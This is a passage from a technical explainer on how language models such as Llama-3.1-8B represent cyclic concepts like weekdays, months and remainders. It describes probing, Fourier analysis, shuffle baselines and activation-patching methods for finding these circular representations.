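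Long and short periods contributed differently to the answer. Accuracy fell to 5.9% when the researchers removed all components with periods longer than about 10 from every attention and MLP output, and to 27.1% when they removed the shorter-period components instead. Removing long periods from the MLPs alone produced answers off by 10, 50 or 100, while removing short ones from attention alone produced errors smaller than 6. The peaks therefore reflected components that affected this model's output.

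*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports periodic peaks in transformers, older recurrent networks and classical word embeddings, but only some of these allow a linear function to classify a number by its remainder. The paper proves that a concentrated spectrum is necessary for such classification but not sufficient. For period 2, for example, the Fourier component is the sum of the embeddings of all even numbers minus the sum for all odd numbers. A large value means that the two averages differ. But if the individual embeddings scatter widely around those averages, the two groups can still overlap, and no later layer could separate them reliably with a linear readout.

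### Fourier probes for every period

A Fourier probe tests directly whether a remainder is readable. It has the same target as a circular probe but uses the full activation. Feucht and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on prompts of the form "a+b=", with both numbers from 1 to 199, and recorded the activation h at the final token. For each period T from 1 to 150, they trained one probe for the sine and one for the cosine of the sum's angle. The two losses are the averages over all prompts of

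[w_sin · h + b_sin − sin(2π(a+b)/T)]²

[w_cos · h + b_cos − cos(2π(a+b)/T)]²

where each w is a vector of 4,096 weights and each b is a single number. They trained every probe separately for 500 passes over the data and repeated the procedure at every layer.

Testing all the periods shows whether some can be recovered better than others. If the activation contained a separate direction for every possible sum, a linear probe could fit waves of any period equally well. Uneven scores therefore suggest that the sums are represented with a more specific structure. Feucht and colleagues report that periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 can be recovered reliably, starting at around layer 15.

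The evidence for the exact values of the last two periods, 50 and 100, is less precise. The appendix of their paper describes clear scores at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and a strong but more diffuse signal at longer periods. The researchers chose 50 and 100 partly because they fit a base-10 system. Some blurring is unavoidable because waves with similar long periods are hard to tell apart. Waves with periods 100 and 101 are only 14° apart at 398, the largest sum in this experiment, while waves with periods 10 and 11 are half a turn apart after 55 steps. The probes can therefore establish that the model represents the rough size of a sum periodically, but they can't identify a period of 100 as precisely as a period of 10.

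At layer 18, the directions for different periods were almost exactly perpendicular, so each circle has its own plane. The researchers then applied the probes, without retraining them, to activations from the months, weekdays and hours tasks. Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in all three. These periods don't match the 12 months of a year or the 7 days of a week, so a search for only the natural period of each concept would have missed them. Feucht and colleagues later used the same probes to steer the model's answers.

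### Comparing shapes and fitting unknown curves

All the probes above assume a circle, so they can show how well a circle fits but not whether another shape would fit better. One solution is to compare how well several candidate shapes account for the same activations. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) ranks shapes by their Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the observed data averaged over all the positions, sizes and other settings that a shape allows. A very flexible shape spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it ranks highest only if the data require that flexibility.

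The candidates included a circle and an open helix, which is a circle stretched along an axis so that it never closes. For addition in GPT-J and Llama, neither had the highest evidence in any case. For multiplication in GPT-J, the circle had the highest evidence in two cases and the open helix in one. A single circle should lose on addition if a number sits on several circles at once. This kind of comparison can only identify the best of the candidate shapes.

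It is also possible to learn the shape from the data. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduces the Manifold Probe for this purpose. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the cosine of an angle. The Manifold Probe looks for a target function f of the concept's value z and a linear readout w of the activation x at the same time, by minimising

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w · xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f J(f)

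J(f) is a penalty for sharp bends, and the two λs set the strength of the penalties. Without a further condition, f = 0 would fit perfectly, so f must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The method finds the best function, then the next best one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For fixed penalties, an eigenvalue calculation gives all of them at once. A second regression then finds the direction in which the activation changes with each function, and together these directions trace out a curve. If the activations were spread evenly around a circle, the first two functions should be a cosine and a sine, perhaps with a different starting point.

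Modell tested the method on time and space in Llama 2 7B. For time, Modell used 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, with half of them as a test set. At layer 16 the release dates lay on a bent curve that roughly separated the decades, and the model represented some of the learned functions more precisely than the date itself. The derivation assumes that the concept's value is independent of everything else in the text. Release dates are unlikely to meet this assumption exactly, because musical styles and film titles change with the decade.

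This method would need some changes to find cycles in the calendar. Modell's flexible curves for time have two ends, so a search for a cycle would need functions whose ends meet, which the method allows. The bigger difficulty is that the penalty on bends constrains a curve through seven weekdays far less than a curve through thousands of dates.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on what the researcher already knows and how much labelled data there is:

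| Starting point | Method | Likely failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts that differ in little except the concept | PCA | Something else varies more and hides the circle |
| Plenty of ordinary text, no concept in mind | Autoencoder clustering | One circle ends up in several clusters |
| A known cycle and few prompts | Circular probe | The circle lies outside the top components, or a few points fit by chance |
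| Single-token numbers, unknown period | Fourier transform of embeddings or logits | There is a peak, but the remainders overlap |
| Thousands of labelled sums, unknown period | Fourier probes | Neighbouring long periods give similar scores |
| A few specific shapes to choose between | Comparison of evidence | The true shape is not on the list |
| Many labelled values, unknown shape | Manifold Probe | The value is correlated with other content |

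Recording Mistral's activations for the autoencoders took Engels and colleagues about 60 hours, and training took another 36. They then inspected some 2,000 clusters by eye. PCA or a circular probe on 49 prompts takes a moment, so it makes sense to start with those two for weekdays or months and to use an autoencoder to look for cycles nobody has thought of.

For a calendar question, researchers need to search more than one token position and try more than one period. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe with period 12 at the word "August" finds the months, but finding the sum of 14 requires probing the final token with the periods of ordinary numbers.

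## Judging whether a circle is real and why it is there

A circular probe with five components reaches an average R² of 5/6 on the seven weekdays even when the days are placed around the circle in random order. The calculation behind that figure shows how much of a good fit could be due to chance and which controls can detect an accidental circle.

### How well a probe fits a shuffled week

If the activation depends only on the weekday, the data are seven points in six dimensions, and PCA keeps five of the six. The target cosines, one per day, form a list in the six-dimensional space of seven-number lists that sum to zero. The probe can only produce weighted sums of the five component scores, which span five of those dimensions. The least-squares fit is the weighted sum closest to the target, and R² is its squared length as a fraction of the target's.

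Now assign the days to the points in a random order. Averaged over all 5,040 orders, the target extends equally far in each of the six dimensions, so the probe retains five sixths of it. The sines give the same result. For m values and k components,

average R² = k/(m − 1)

This holds for any arrangement of the points that spans k dimensions, with or without a circle:

| Components kept | Weekdays, shuffled | Months, shuffled |
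| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

With five components, the weekday probe has an R² of at least 0.5 for any order of the days, because the single dimension left out can account for at most half of the combined variance of the cosine and sine.

Researchers need a shuffled-order baseline, which they get by refitting the probe with the days of the week in other orders and checking where the true order ranks. A probe fits a rotated or reversed circle equally well, so only 360 of the 5,040 orders are distinct, and all of them can be tried. Months have 19,958,400 distinct orders, but a random sample of a few thousand is enough.

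The shuffle has to keep each day's labels together. If researchers shuffled the labels of 49 weekday prompts one by one, two prompts about Monday could get different targets. The average R² after shuffling would fall to 5/48, or about 0.10, and any model that merely groups its activations by weekday would seem to have a circle.

Fitting the probe to six weekdays and testing it on the seventh is a useful second control, but five PCA components are too many for it. With five components and a constant term, the probe fits the six days perfectly whatever order they are assigned around the circle, and its prediction for the seventh depends entirely on the dimension that PCA discarded as least important. With two components, a good fit to the six days is informative, and the probe should then place the seventh in the gap between its neighbours.

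PCA plots avoid the problem because PCA doesn't use the labels. If the seven days were arranged around a circle at random, they would be in calendar order one time in 360. A ring of days in the right order is therefore good evidence if it comes from a single plot, but 32 layers with ten pairs of components each make 320 plots, and someone who searches them all could well find such a ring by chance. This overstates the risk, because neighbouring layers have similar activations. For months the odds are one in 20 million, so a ring of months in the right order is much harder to dismiss.

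### One feature or two

Even a circle that passes these tests could be two unrelated features plotted together. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into parts a and b that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts. Dog breeds, each with its own direction, are an example of parts that are never active together.

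Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers measure how close they come. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where the minimum is over all rotations. I(a; b) is the mutual information, the average of log[p(a,b)/(p(a)p(b))], and it is zero when one coordinate reveals nothing about the other. On a circle of radius 1, a horizontal coordinate of 0.5 leaves only two possible vertical ones, 0.87 and −0.87. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence, so S is high. For a round Gaussian cloud it is zero.

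The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

where the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. The inequality selects the points inside a thin straight band, and the index is the largest share of points that any such band can hold. ε, which Engels and colleagues set to 0.1, determines its thickness. If two features lie on perpendicular axes and are never active together, a band along the busier axis holds at least half the points. For points spread evenly around a circle, the best band runs along the rim and holds only about 22%. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high S and a low M_ε.

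Engels and colleagues computed both indices for the 1,000 clusters of GPT-2's autoencoder features, averaging over several pairs of principal components, and ranked the clusters by (1 − M_ε) × S. Weekdays came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. Another way of combining the indices put them 8th, 105th and 12th, so the ranking of months depends heavily on the formula. The indices are good at narrowing a search, but other clusters scored higher than these three, and the researchers don't know whether those clusters represent something they failed to recognise.

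They also note that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based". A high S means that two coordinates depend on each other across the text the model reads, whether or not any later layer uses them. They considered a definition based on computation, in which a subspace qualifies only if swapping its contents between prompts also swaps the answers. They rejected it because it requires a chosen set of prompts, which rules out an open-ended search.

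### Periodic spectra without readable remainders

*Convergent Evolution*, which proves that a Fourier peak doesn't guarantee readable remainders, also examines when the two come apart. Its researchers found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM, and in the older word vectors GloVe and FastText. They found the same peaks without any model, in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. (Presumably this is because people write round numbers more often.)

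They then trained several networks themselves, each with roughly 230 to 320 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They used Llama 3's tokenizer and studied the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. Besides a transformer, they trained an LSTM, which is an older type of recurrent network, and two modern recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. For each period T, they fitted a linear classifier that predicts a number's remainder from its embedding, and scored it with Cohen's κ:

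κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Guessing gives 0% and perfect classification 100%. The scores for T = 10, which amounts to reading the last digit, depended on the network and on the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training:

| Network | Muon optimizer | AdamW optimizer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
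| LSTM | – | near 0% |

All these networks had the peaks, and the LSTM's power at period 10 was actually greater than the transformer's.

The peaks reflect only how far apart the averages of the ten last-digit classes are, and the LSTM's embeddings scatter too widely around those averages. The ratio of between-class to within-class variance along the LSTM's best direction was about a hundred times lower than along the transformer's.

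A one-dimensional example from the paper's appendix makes this concrete. Place each number n at the position

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, all numbers up to 999 that end in 0 lie between 0 and 3, those that end in 1 lie between 5 and 8, and so on, so nine cuts separate the classes perfectly. With B = 31, the number 10 moves to position 31, between 6 (at 30) and 7 (at 35), and the classes are so mixed along the line that a linear classifier does little better than guessing. But the class averages are still exactly 5 apart, so the power at period 10 does not change.

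The paper criticises earlier work, including studies by Nanda and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from spectra. Its warning about spectra is right, but the criticism applies less to those two studies, because both also removed frequencies from their networks and saw accuracy fall.

The researchers altered their transformer's training data to find out which information in the text makes remainders readable. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how common each number is, the peaks remained but κ fell to chance. Swapping sequences of numbers between documents, which separates numbers from the words around them, reduced κ at period 10 from 85.4% to 28.8%. When they kept the words but prevented the numbers in a text from interacting, κ was 45.0%. Readable remainders therefore depend on both the surrounding words and the other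 numbers in the text, while the peaks require only the number frequencies.

The architecture matters too. Giving the LSTM residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as a transformer does, raised its κ from chance to 39% at period 10 and 85% at period 2.

Large pretrained models pass this test for the decimal periods. Llama 3 8B scored 100% for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and 99.8% for 3, but was at chance for 7. Its number embeddings therefore don't directly provide the remainder after division by 7 used in weekday arithmetic, although later layers could still compute it.

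### Why addition sometimes produces circles

*Convergent Evolution* also covers transformers trained only on addition problems, where Fourier structure depended on the tokenizer. When the numbers had up to nine digits and the tokenizer split them into groups of three, both Muon and AdamW led to sharp peaks and nearly perfect classification for the divisors 2, 5 and 10. When both inputs and their sum were at most 999, each number was a single token. Classification then stayed near chance for every divisor, and the spectra varied with the optimizer and the random seed. With Muon, the peaks appeared at unrelated frequencies. With AdamW, the network learned to add unseen pairs under one seed but not the other.

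The two tokenizations differ in whether addition requires wrapping round. To add 147,600 and 255,700, a network that writes three digits at a time must produce 300 for the last group, because 600 + 700 = 1,300 and the 1 carries over. Each group is a sum modulo 1,000, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. When each number is a single token, no sum wraps. The training examples would be the same if the rule were addition modulo 1,111, so the task does not favour decimal periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

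Two further experiments support this account. On six-digit addition, a tokenizer that splits numbers into three-digit groups produced the peaks and readable remainders, while one that gave most numbers a single token produced neither. In the second experiment, training in base 15 made remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 readable, as expected from its factors, but training in base 16 produced no readable remainders, not even modulo 2. The researchers attribute this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, since 16 can't be split into two coprime factors greater than 1. Their explanation is plausible, but a result from one base is weak evidence for it.

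### How text puts months on a circle

Months don't need arithmetic to form a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from the frequency with which words occur near each other. They start from word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one fixed vector per word. For words i and j, let P_ij be the probability that they occur together, and P_i and P_j their separate probabilities. The models in effect learn from a table with entries

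M_ij ≈ log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

An entry is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. The coordinates of the word vectors are the leading eigenvectors of this table, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

In the 12 × 12 table for Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and March have roughly the same entry as November and January, because both pairs are two months apart. We can therefore write c_d for the entry of any two months d steps apart. Each row is then the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A table with this pattern is a circulant matrix.

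The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are always waves, whatever the values of c_d. Multiply the table by the list of values cos(2πkj/12) for the months j = 0 to 11, where k is the number of full waves per year. The result for month i is

Σ c_d cos(2πk(i+d)/12) = cos(2πki/12) Σ c_d cos(2πkd/12) − sin(2πki/12) Σ c_d sin(2πkd/12)

with each sum running over d = 0 to 11. The last sum is zero, because the months d steps ahead and d steps behind have the same c_d and opposite sines. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

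λ_k = Σ c_d cos(2πkd/12)

The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_k. The same steps show that the sine wave is also an eigenvector with this eigenvalue. For k = 1, up to a common factor, the two waves give month j the coordinates cos(2πj/12) and sin(2πj/12), which are the cyclic representation with period 12.

This pair comes first if nearby months occur together more often than distant ones. For example, suppose c_d falls evenly from 6 for a month with itself to 0 for months half a year apart. Then λ_1 is 14.9, λ_3 is 2 and λ_5 is 1.1, while λ_2, λ_4 and λ_6 are zero. Subtracting the average removes the k = 0 wave, which gives every month the same value. The circle accounts for 83% of the variance, and a plot of the top two components shows the twelve months evenly spaced around it.

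*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows the same effect in practice. Its researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each of 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text. When they applied PCA directly to the twelve columns for the months, the months formed a circle without any network. They then trained an autoencoder to compress the 10,000 entries into 1,000 numbers and rebuild them, and its vectors for the months also formed a circle. When they gave the autoencoder more dimensions, the circle disappeared and the months moved to nearly perpendicular directions. Correlations in the text make a circle possible, but in this experiment the network adopted it because its dimensions were limited.

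### Bent loops and missing months

The other waves are also present in real data. Karkada and colleagues find that for calendar words c_d falls off roughly exponentially, which gives every higher k some weight, but less as k grows. These waves bend the circle out of its plane.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, observed this bending in Mistral 7B. They took the weekday and month activations that Engels and colleagues had rebuilt from autoencoder features, scaled them all to length one and plotted three components instead of two. The rings that looked flat in two dimensions are loops that also rise and fall along the third. The points are still in a cycle, but "circle" describes their projection onto a plane better than their actual shape.

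Distances along such a loop can be regular even when it bends. Modell and colleagues assume that, for nearby values of a concept, the cosine similarity of two representations depends only on how far apart the values are. They prove that distance along the curve is then proportional to distance in the concept, so a week in January would cover the same length of curve as a week in July. They also suggest that bending is useful, because a curve that extends into more dimensions lets later layers read more functions of the date with a dot product. In the account based on text statistics, the bends arise whether or not anything uses them. The two explanations are compatible, and the shape alone can't show which is right.

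The circle of months in word embeddings does not depend only on how often months occur together. Karkada and colleagues took a table of how often 25,000 words occur together in Wikipedia, deleted all the entries for pairs of months, and recomputed 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order, leaving out "May", which is also a common verb. The rest of the vocabulary is enough to place each month in the year, because seasonal words like "ski" occur more with December than with August, and others like "beach" do the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words could restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" could not.

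This also explains why such circles are robust. If every seasonal word has its own peak time of year, the eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas the months contribute only 144 entries to the matrix. The proof covers word embedding models, not transformers, but Karkada and colleagues found closely matching shapes in large language models. A transformer can also use context to sharpen the circle. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the representations of the months became more circular from layer to layer.

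### A circle without a calculation

Circles from text statistics and circles built for arithmetic can look identical on a plot. In the small networks trained on modular addition, each pair of numbers appears only once in the data, so there are no correlations to copy. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* attributes the circles in these networks to "value-coding", meaning that the network represents a cosine and a sine because it needs their values. In one such network, when the researchers kept only the directions of the important waves in the embeddings, accuracy was 94%. When they removed only those directions, it fell to 3%.

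One proposed check is whether a shape matches the correlations in the data. If it does, the shape probably comes from them. When a language model represents the months of the year as a circle, this check can't show whether the model also computes with the circle, because the correlations are always present in the text and later layers can use a circle that arose from them.

A circle also does not imply that the model can do the arithmetic. Word vectors derived from a table of counts perform no calculation, yet their months lie on a circle. GPT-2 has circles of weekdays and months but does no better than guessing on calendar questions. It may use the circles for something else, such as predicting which month a text will mention next.

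## Patching whole activations to see where the number travels

The simplest way to test whether a model uses an activation is to replace all of it and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can do this without knowing whether the activation contains a circle. Repeating the test at different tokens and layers shows where the offset, the input concept and the answer affect the output, and therefore where a circle could matter.

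### The procedure

For a pair of weekday questions, activation patching takes six steps:

1. Choose a counterfactual prompt, such as "What day is three days after Monday?" (Thursday), and an original prompt, such as "What day is five days after Friday?" (Wednesday).
2. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the activation at every token after every layer.
3. Run the model on the original prompt and record its ordinary output.
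4. Run it on the original prompt again, but at one layer and one token replace the activation with the stored one from the same place.
5. Let the remaining layers finish and score the output.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every layer and token, and average the scores over many pairs.

The result is a map with one cell for each layer and token pair. Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe the same three runs in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, as does *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts.

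This pair of questions has four possible outcomes, each with a different answer:

| What the patch moves | Resulting calculation | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing that later layers use | Friday + 5 | Wednesday |
| The offset | Friday + 3 | Monday |
| The weekday | Monday + 5 | Saturday |
| Both inputs, or the finished answer | Monday + 3 | Thursday |

Researchers make the map to see what happens between the input and the final layer's output. Some cells at either end are predictable. Before the first layer, replacing the vector for "Friday" with the one for "Monday" is the same as changing the word in the prompt, so the output should be Saturday. A patch at the last token does nothing there, because both prompts end with the same cue. After the final layer, a patch at the last token must produce Thursday, because the model computes its output from that vector alone.

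A 12-token question in a 32-layer model gives a map of 384 cells, and testing 4,096 pairs per cell would take about 1.6 million patched runs. Faster methods estimate the effects from gradients, but *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) still uses activation patching as the reference for checking them.

The residual stream adds up the outputs of successive layers, so a patch that works after layer 18 may carry information that was added many layers earlier. Researchers therefore look for the layer at which the effect first appears. They can also patch only the output of one attention block or MLP. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend patching the residual stream first and then smaller components in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

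The effects of patching smaller components don't simply add up. When Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of three, five or ten neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times as large as the sum of the separate effects. They advise patching single layers first.

### Restoring an answer or breaking one

Many patching experiments use a "clean" prompt that the model answers correctly and a "corrupted" one that removes or changes the answer. Researchers can patch in either direction. In denoising, they insert a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the right answer returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it. In noising, they insert a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the right answer disappears, the clean activation it replaced was necessary for that answer.

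Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions of patching can give different results. Suppose the clean question is "three days after Monday" and the corrupted one is "five days after Friday". Restoring only the weekday in the corrupted run doesn't bring back Thursday, because the offset is still wrong, but corrupting only the weekday in the clean run breaks the answer. The weekday is therefore necessary but not sufficient, like one input to a logical AND.

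The opposite happens when a model has redundant components. If two attention heads each copy the offset to the last token and either is enough, as in a logical OR, restoring one repairs the corrupted run, but corrupting only one leaves the clean run intact.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a general rule. Noising finds every input to an AND gate but can miss inputs to an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. Most automated searches for a model's important components use only noising, so they tend to miss backup routes. Chen and colleagues run both and compare the results to work out which connections behave like an AND gate and which like an OR gate.

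Real backups are usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the remaining components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, so noising still revealed the other 30%.

An activation may hold relevant information even if patching it leaves the output unchanged. It may hold one of two inputs that both have to change, or one of two copies of the same information. *PatchLens* interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere, which is only one of the possible explanations.

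Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it, so it measures something different. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows for a single block that a patch's effect depends on how much a component's contribution differs between the two prompts, while an ablation's effect depends on how large that contribution is in the altered run. Patching a component that adds 5 to the right answer's logit on both prompts would have no effect, but ablating it would have a large one.

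The labels "clean" and "corrupted" don't fit calendar questions well, because both prompts are valid questions with definite answers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) deals with the same problem in prompt pairs that contrast short-term and long-term preferences. It treats disrupting one answer as recovering the other, and doesn't claim to have tested whether a single mechanism is necessary and sufficient.

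A patch that changes the output from Wednesday to Thursday shows that the inserted activation was sufficient for Thursday in that prompt and that the output depended on the activation it replaced. If the patch instead produces Monday, the output matches neither prompt's answer, and researchers need the table of predictions above to recognise that the offset has moved.

### Matched prompts or added noise

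Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words, instead of writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the words for similar ones, such as "the Eiffel Tower" for "the Colosseum". On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of patching the MLPs was two to five times higher with noise than with matched words. Someone using only noise would have concluded that the model recalls facts in a much narrower range of layers than the matched words indicate.

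Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise puts the model into states it doesn't normally reach, and they found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small. They used sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Certain heads attend to the right name and copy it. On 500 ordinary prompts, these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. When matched words reversed the roles of the two names, the heads still worked and switched to the other name. With noise, they split their attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

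Restoring an earlier group of heads that guides this choice then brought back the full effect with matched words (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 with noise. The noise had damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda recommend matched words wherever the prompts can be lined up token by token, though they do not conclude that all results from noise are wrong.

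Matched prompts also let researchers choose what to look for, since a patch can reveal only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the prompts. Both weekday questions ask for a day of the week, so components that recognise this kind of question, or that raise the scores of all seven days equally, will not show up on the map even if the model couldn't answer without them.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses this selectivity on multiple-choice questions. One kind of counterfactual gives the correct option a different symbol, and the other gives it different content. For calendar questions, changing both the weekday and the offset keeps the possible outcomes distinguishable.

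Even with matched prompts, patching combines one activation from the Monday question with the rest from the Friday question, a mixture the model would never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, warn that interventions often push activations outside their natural range and may switch on pathways the model doesn't otherwise use. Their measurements cover methods that construct a new vector, whereas a whole-activation patch inserts one the model has produced.

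Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whole-activation patches in four models with up to about 7 billion parameters. They forced the later MLP neurons back into their normal ranges and checked whether the patched answer survived. None of the successful patches depended substantially on out-of-range neurons. However, the test can miss misleading successes that rely on unusual combinations of in-range neurons. When Liu and Chen planted artificial pathways in the models, it caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80% to 94% of those that relied on out-of-range neurons. The tasks were also grammatical, such as choosing between "is" and "are", so the result is reassuring but not direct evidence about calendar arithmetic.

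### Scoring a patched run

The most common score is based on the logit difference,

LD = logit(counterfactual answer) − logit(original answer)

which researchers normalise so that 0 means no change and 1 means complete transfer:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_original) / (LD_counterfactual − LD_original)

Suppose the runs give these logits:

| Run | Thursday | Wednesday | LD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
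| Counterfactual prompt | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Original prompt | 11 | 15 | −4 |
| Original prompt, patched | 15 | 14 | 1 |

The effect is (1 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.5, so the patch moved the model halfway from one answer to the other. *Reason to Rote* (2025) applies the same formula to logits under the name "faithfulness".

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other scores because each component adds to the logits, so partial contributions remain visible. It also cancels out anything that raises both answers' logits equally. But the difference can also rise because the original answer's logit fell. If the patch left Thursday's logit at 11 and cut Wednesday's to 10, the effect would again be 0.5. *Temporal Preference Concepts* also reports the log-probability of each answer separately to guard against this.

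On calendar questions, a patch can also produce a third answer. If it moves only the offset, and Monday has the highest logit at 19 while Thursday and Wednesday are both at 11, the logit difference between Thursday and Wednesday is 0 and the effect is 0.4. This looks like a partial transfer of Thursday, but the patch successfully transferred the offset.

Probabilities are easier to understand than logits but can distort the size of an effect. Adding 2 to an answer's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.2% to only 1.5% but one of 27% to 73%. Using probabilities can also make it harder to find components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, corruption had already cut the right answer's average probability to 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. As a result, one harmful head was visible in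 the logit difference but not in the probability.

Accuracy, including interchange intervention accuracy, counts only whether the predicted answer comes first. It suits calendar questions because it can test for any of the seven days, but it misses changes in the logits that don't alter which answer comes first. When Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 Medium on a question about the Eiffel Tower, the right answer's rank jumped around layer 15, where its logit overtook the others, but did not reflect the other changes in the logit difference. A sudden change on an accuracy map can therefore be the end of a gradual build-up.

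With hundreds of cells, some will also stand out by chance. *Temporal Preference Concepts* tests 36 layers and calls an effect significant if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, without correcting for the number of tests. Even if the patches had no effect, about two of the 36 layers would pass. A run of neighbouring layers with similar effects is more convincing than an isolated cell.

### The map for Llama-3.1-8B

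Feucht and colleagues used whole-activation patching to decide where to look more closely. They made maps for the weekday, month and hour tasks with 4,096 pairs each, testing separately for the movement of the offset, the input concept and the answer. The weekday results were:

| Patched token | Layers | What moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekday | Up to about 15–17 | The weekday |
| Weekday | Later layers | Nothing |
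| Last token | 15 | The offset, in 81% of patches |
| Last token | From about 18 | The answer |

In their example of moving the offset, they patch the layer 15 activation from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday", and the model answers Saturday, which is two days after Thursday. Saturday is also five days after Monday, so we can't tell from this pair alone whether the offset or the weekday moved.

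The 81% match rate is much stronger evidence than the example. If the weekdays and offsets were evenly spread, a patch that moved only the weekday, the whole answer, or nothing at all would match the offset prediction in about one pair in seven (14%). Some of the remaining 19% may be the model's own mistakes. It answers both questions in a pair correctly, but it may get the combined question wrong.

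### Is the answer computed at the last token or copied there?

Finding the answer at the last token doesn't show that the model computed it there. Attention can bring the offset into the weekday's vector, so the model could compute the answer at the weekday token and then copy it to the last one.

Feucht and colleagues argue against this using the offset patch at layer 15. The patch changes the offset at the last token but leaves the weekday alone, and the model then answers for the new combination. If the last token had received a finished answer from elsewhere, changing the offset there would not have produced Saturday, the day two days after Thursday.

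The argument is stronger because attention never reads from later tokens, so nothing inserted at the last token can affect the activation at "Thursday". The model can therefore combine the inserted offset with Thursday only at the last token, after layer 15.

The patches at the weekday token are consistent with this, because they change the input weekday but keep the original offset. If the model had copied a finished answer from that token, the patches would have transferred the whole answer.

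Feucht and colleagues conclude that the model copies the offset to the last token by layer 15, copies the weekday there a little later, and has a result around layer 18. Because patches at the weekday token stop working after layer 17, they suggest that an attention head in layer 18 copies the weekday. But in describing their weekday map, they say more loosely that the patches stop working at layers 15 to 17, which would also fit several heads reading the weekday in successive layers. They draw the same overall conclusion for months and hours, but the 81% figure is only for weekdays.

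### What a whole-activation patch leaves open

At the last token, whole-activation patching can't isolate the input weekday. The offset always arrives first, so by the time the vector contains the weekday it also contains the offset, and a patch moves both. For the pair in the procedure above, the output changes from Monday when only the offset moves to Thursday when both move. It should not be Saturday, the result of moving only the weekday, at any layer.

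For the same reason, the map can't show exactly when the model does the addition. If the last token held both inputs but the model had not yet added them, the patch would still produce Thursday, because later layers would add them. A successful transfer at layer 18 therefore shows that the last token holds all the information needed for the answer by then. Feucht and colleagues patched smaller subspaces to separate the inputs from the result and place the main step in layer 18's MLP.

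Whole-activation patching is more decisive when it has no effect. Circular probes recover the weekday circle at the weekday token throughout the model, but after layer 17, replacing the entire activation at that token, circle included, no longer changes the answer. By then the model has already extracted the information it uses for this question. Any influence of that circle on the answer must therefore come from earlier layers, which a probe alone would not have shown.

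In the earlier layers, where the patch works, it replaces all 4,096 coordinates at once, so it shows that the activation carries the weekday but not which part carries it or in what form. Patching has the same limitation for the offset at layer 15, which could be stored as positions on circles of period 2, 5 and 10 or as a separate direction for each number word. To test whether a circular representation matters, researchers have to replace only the directions that contain it.

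## Replacing only the circular part of an activation

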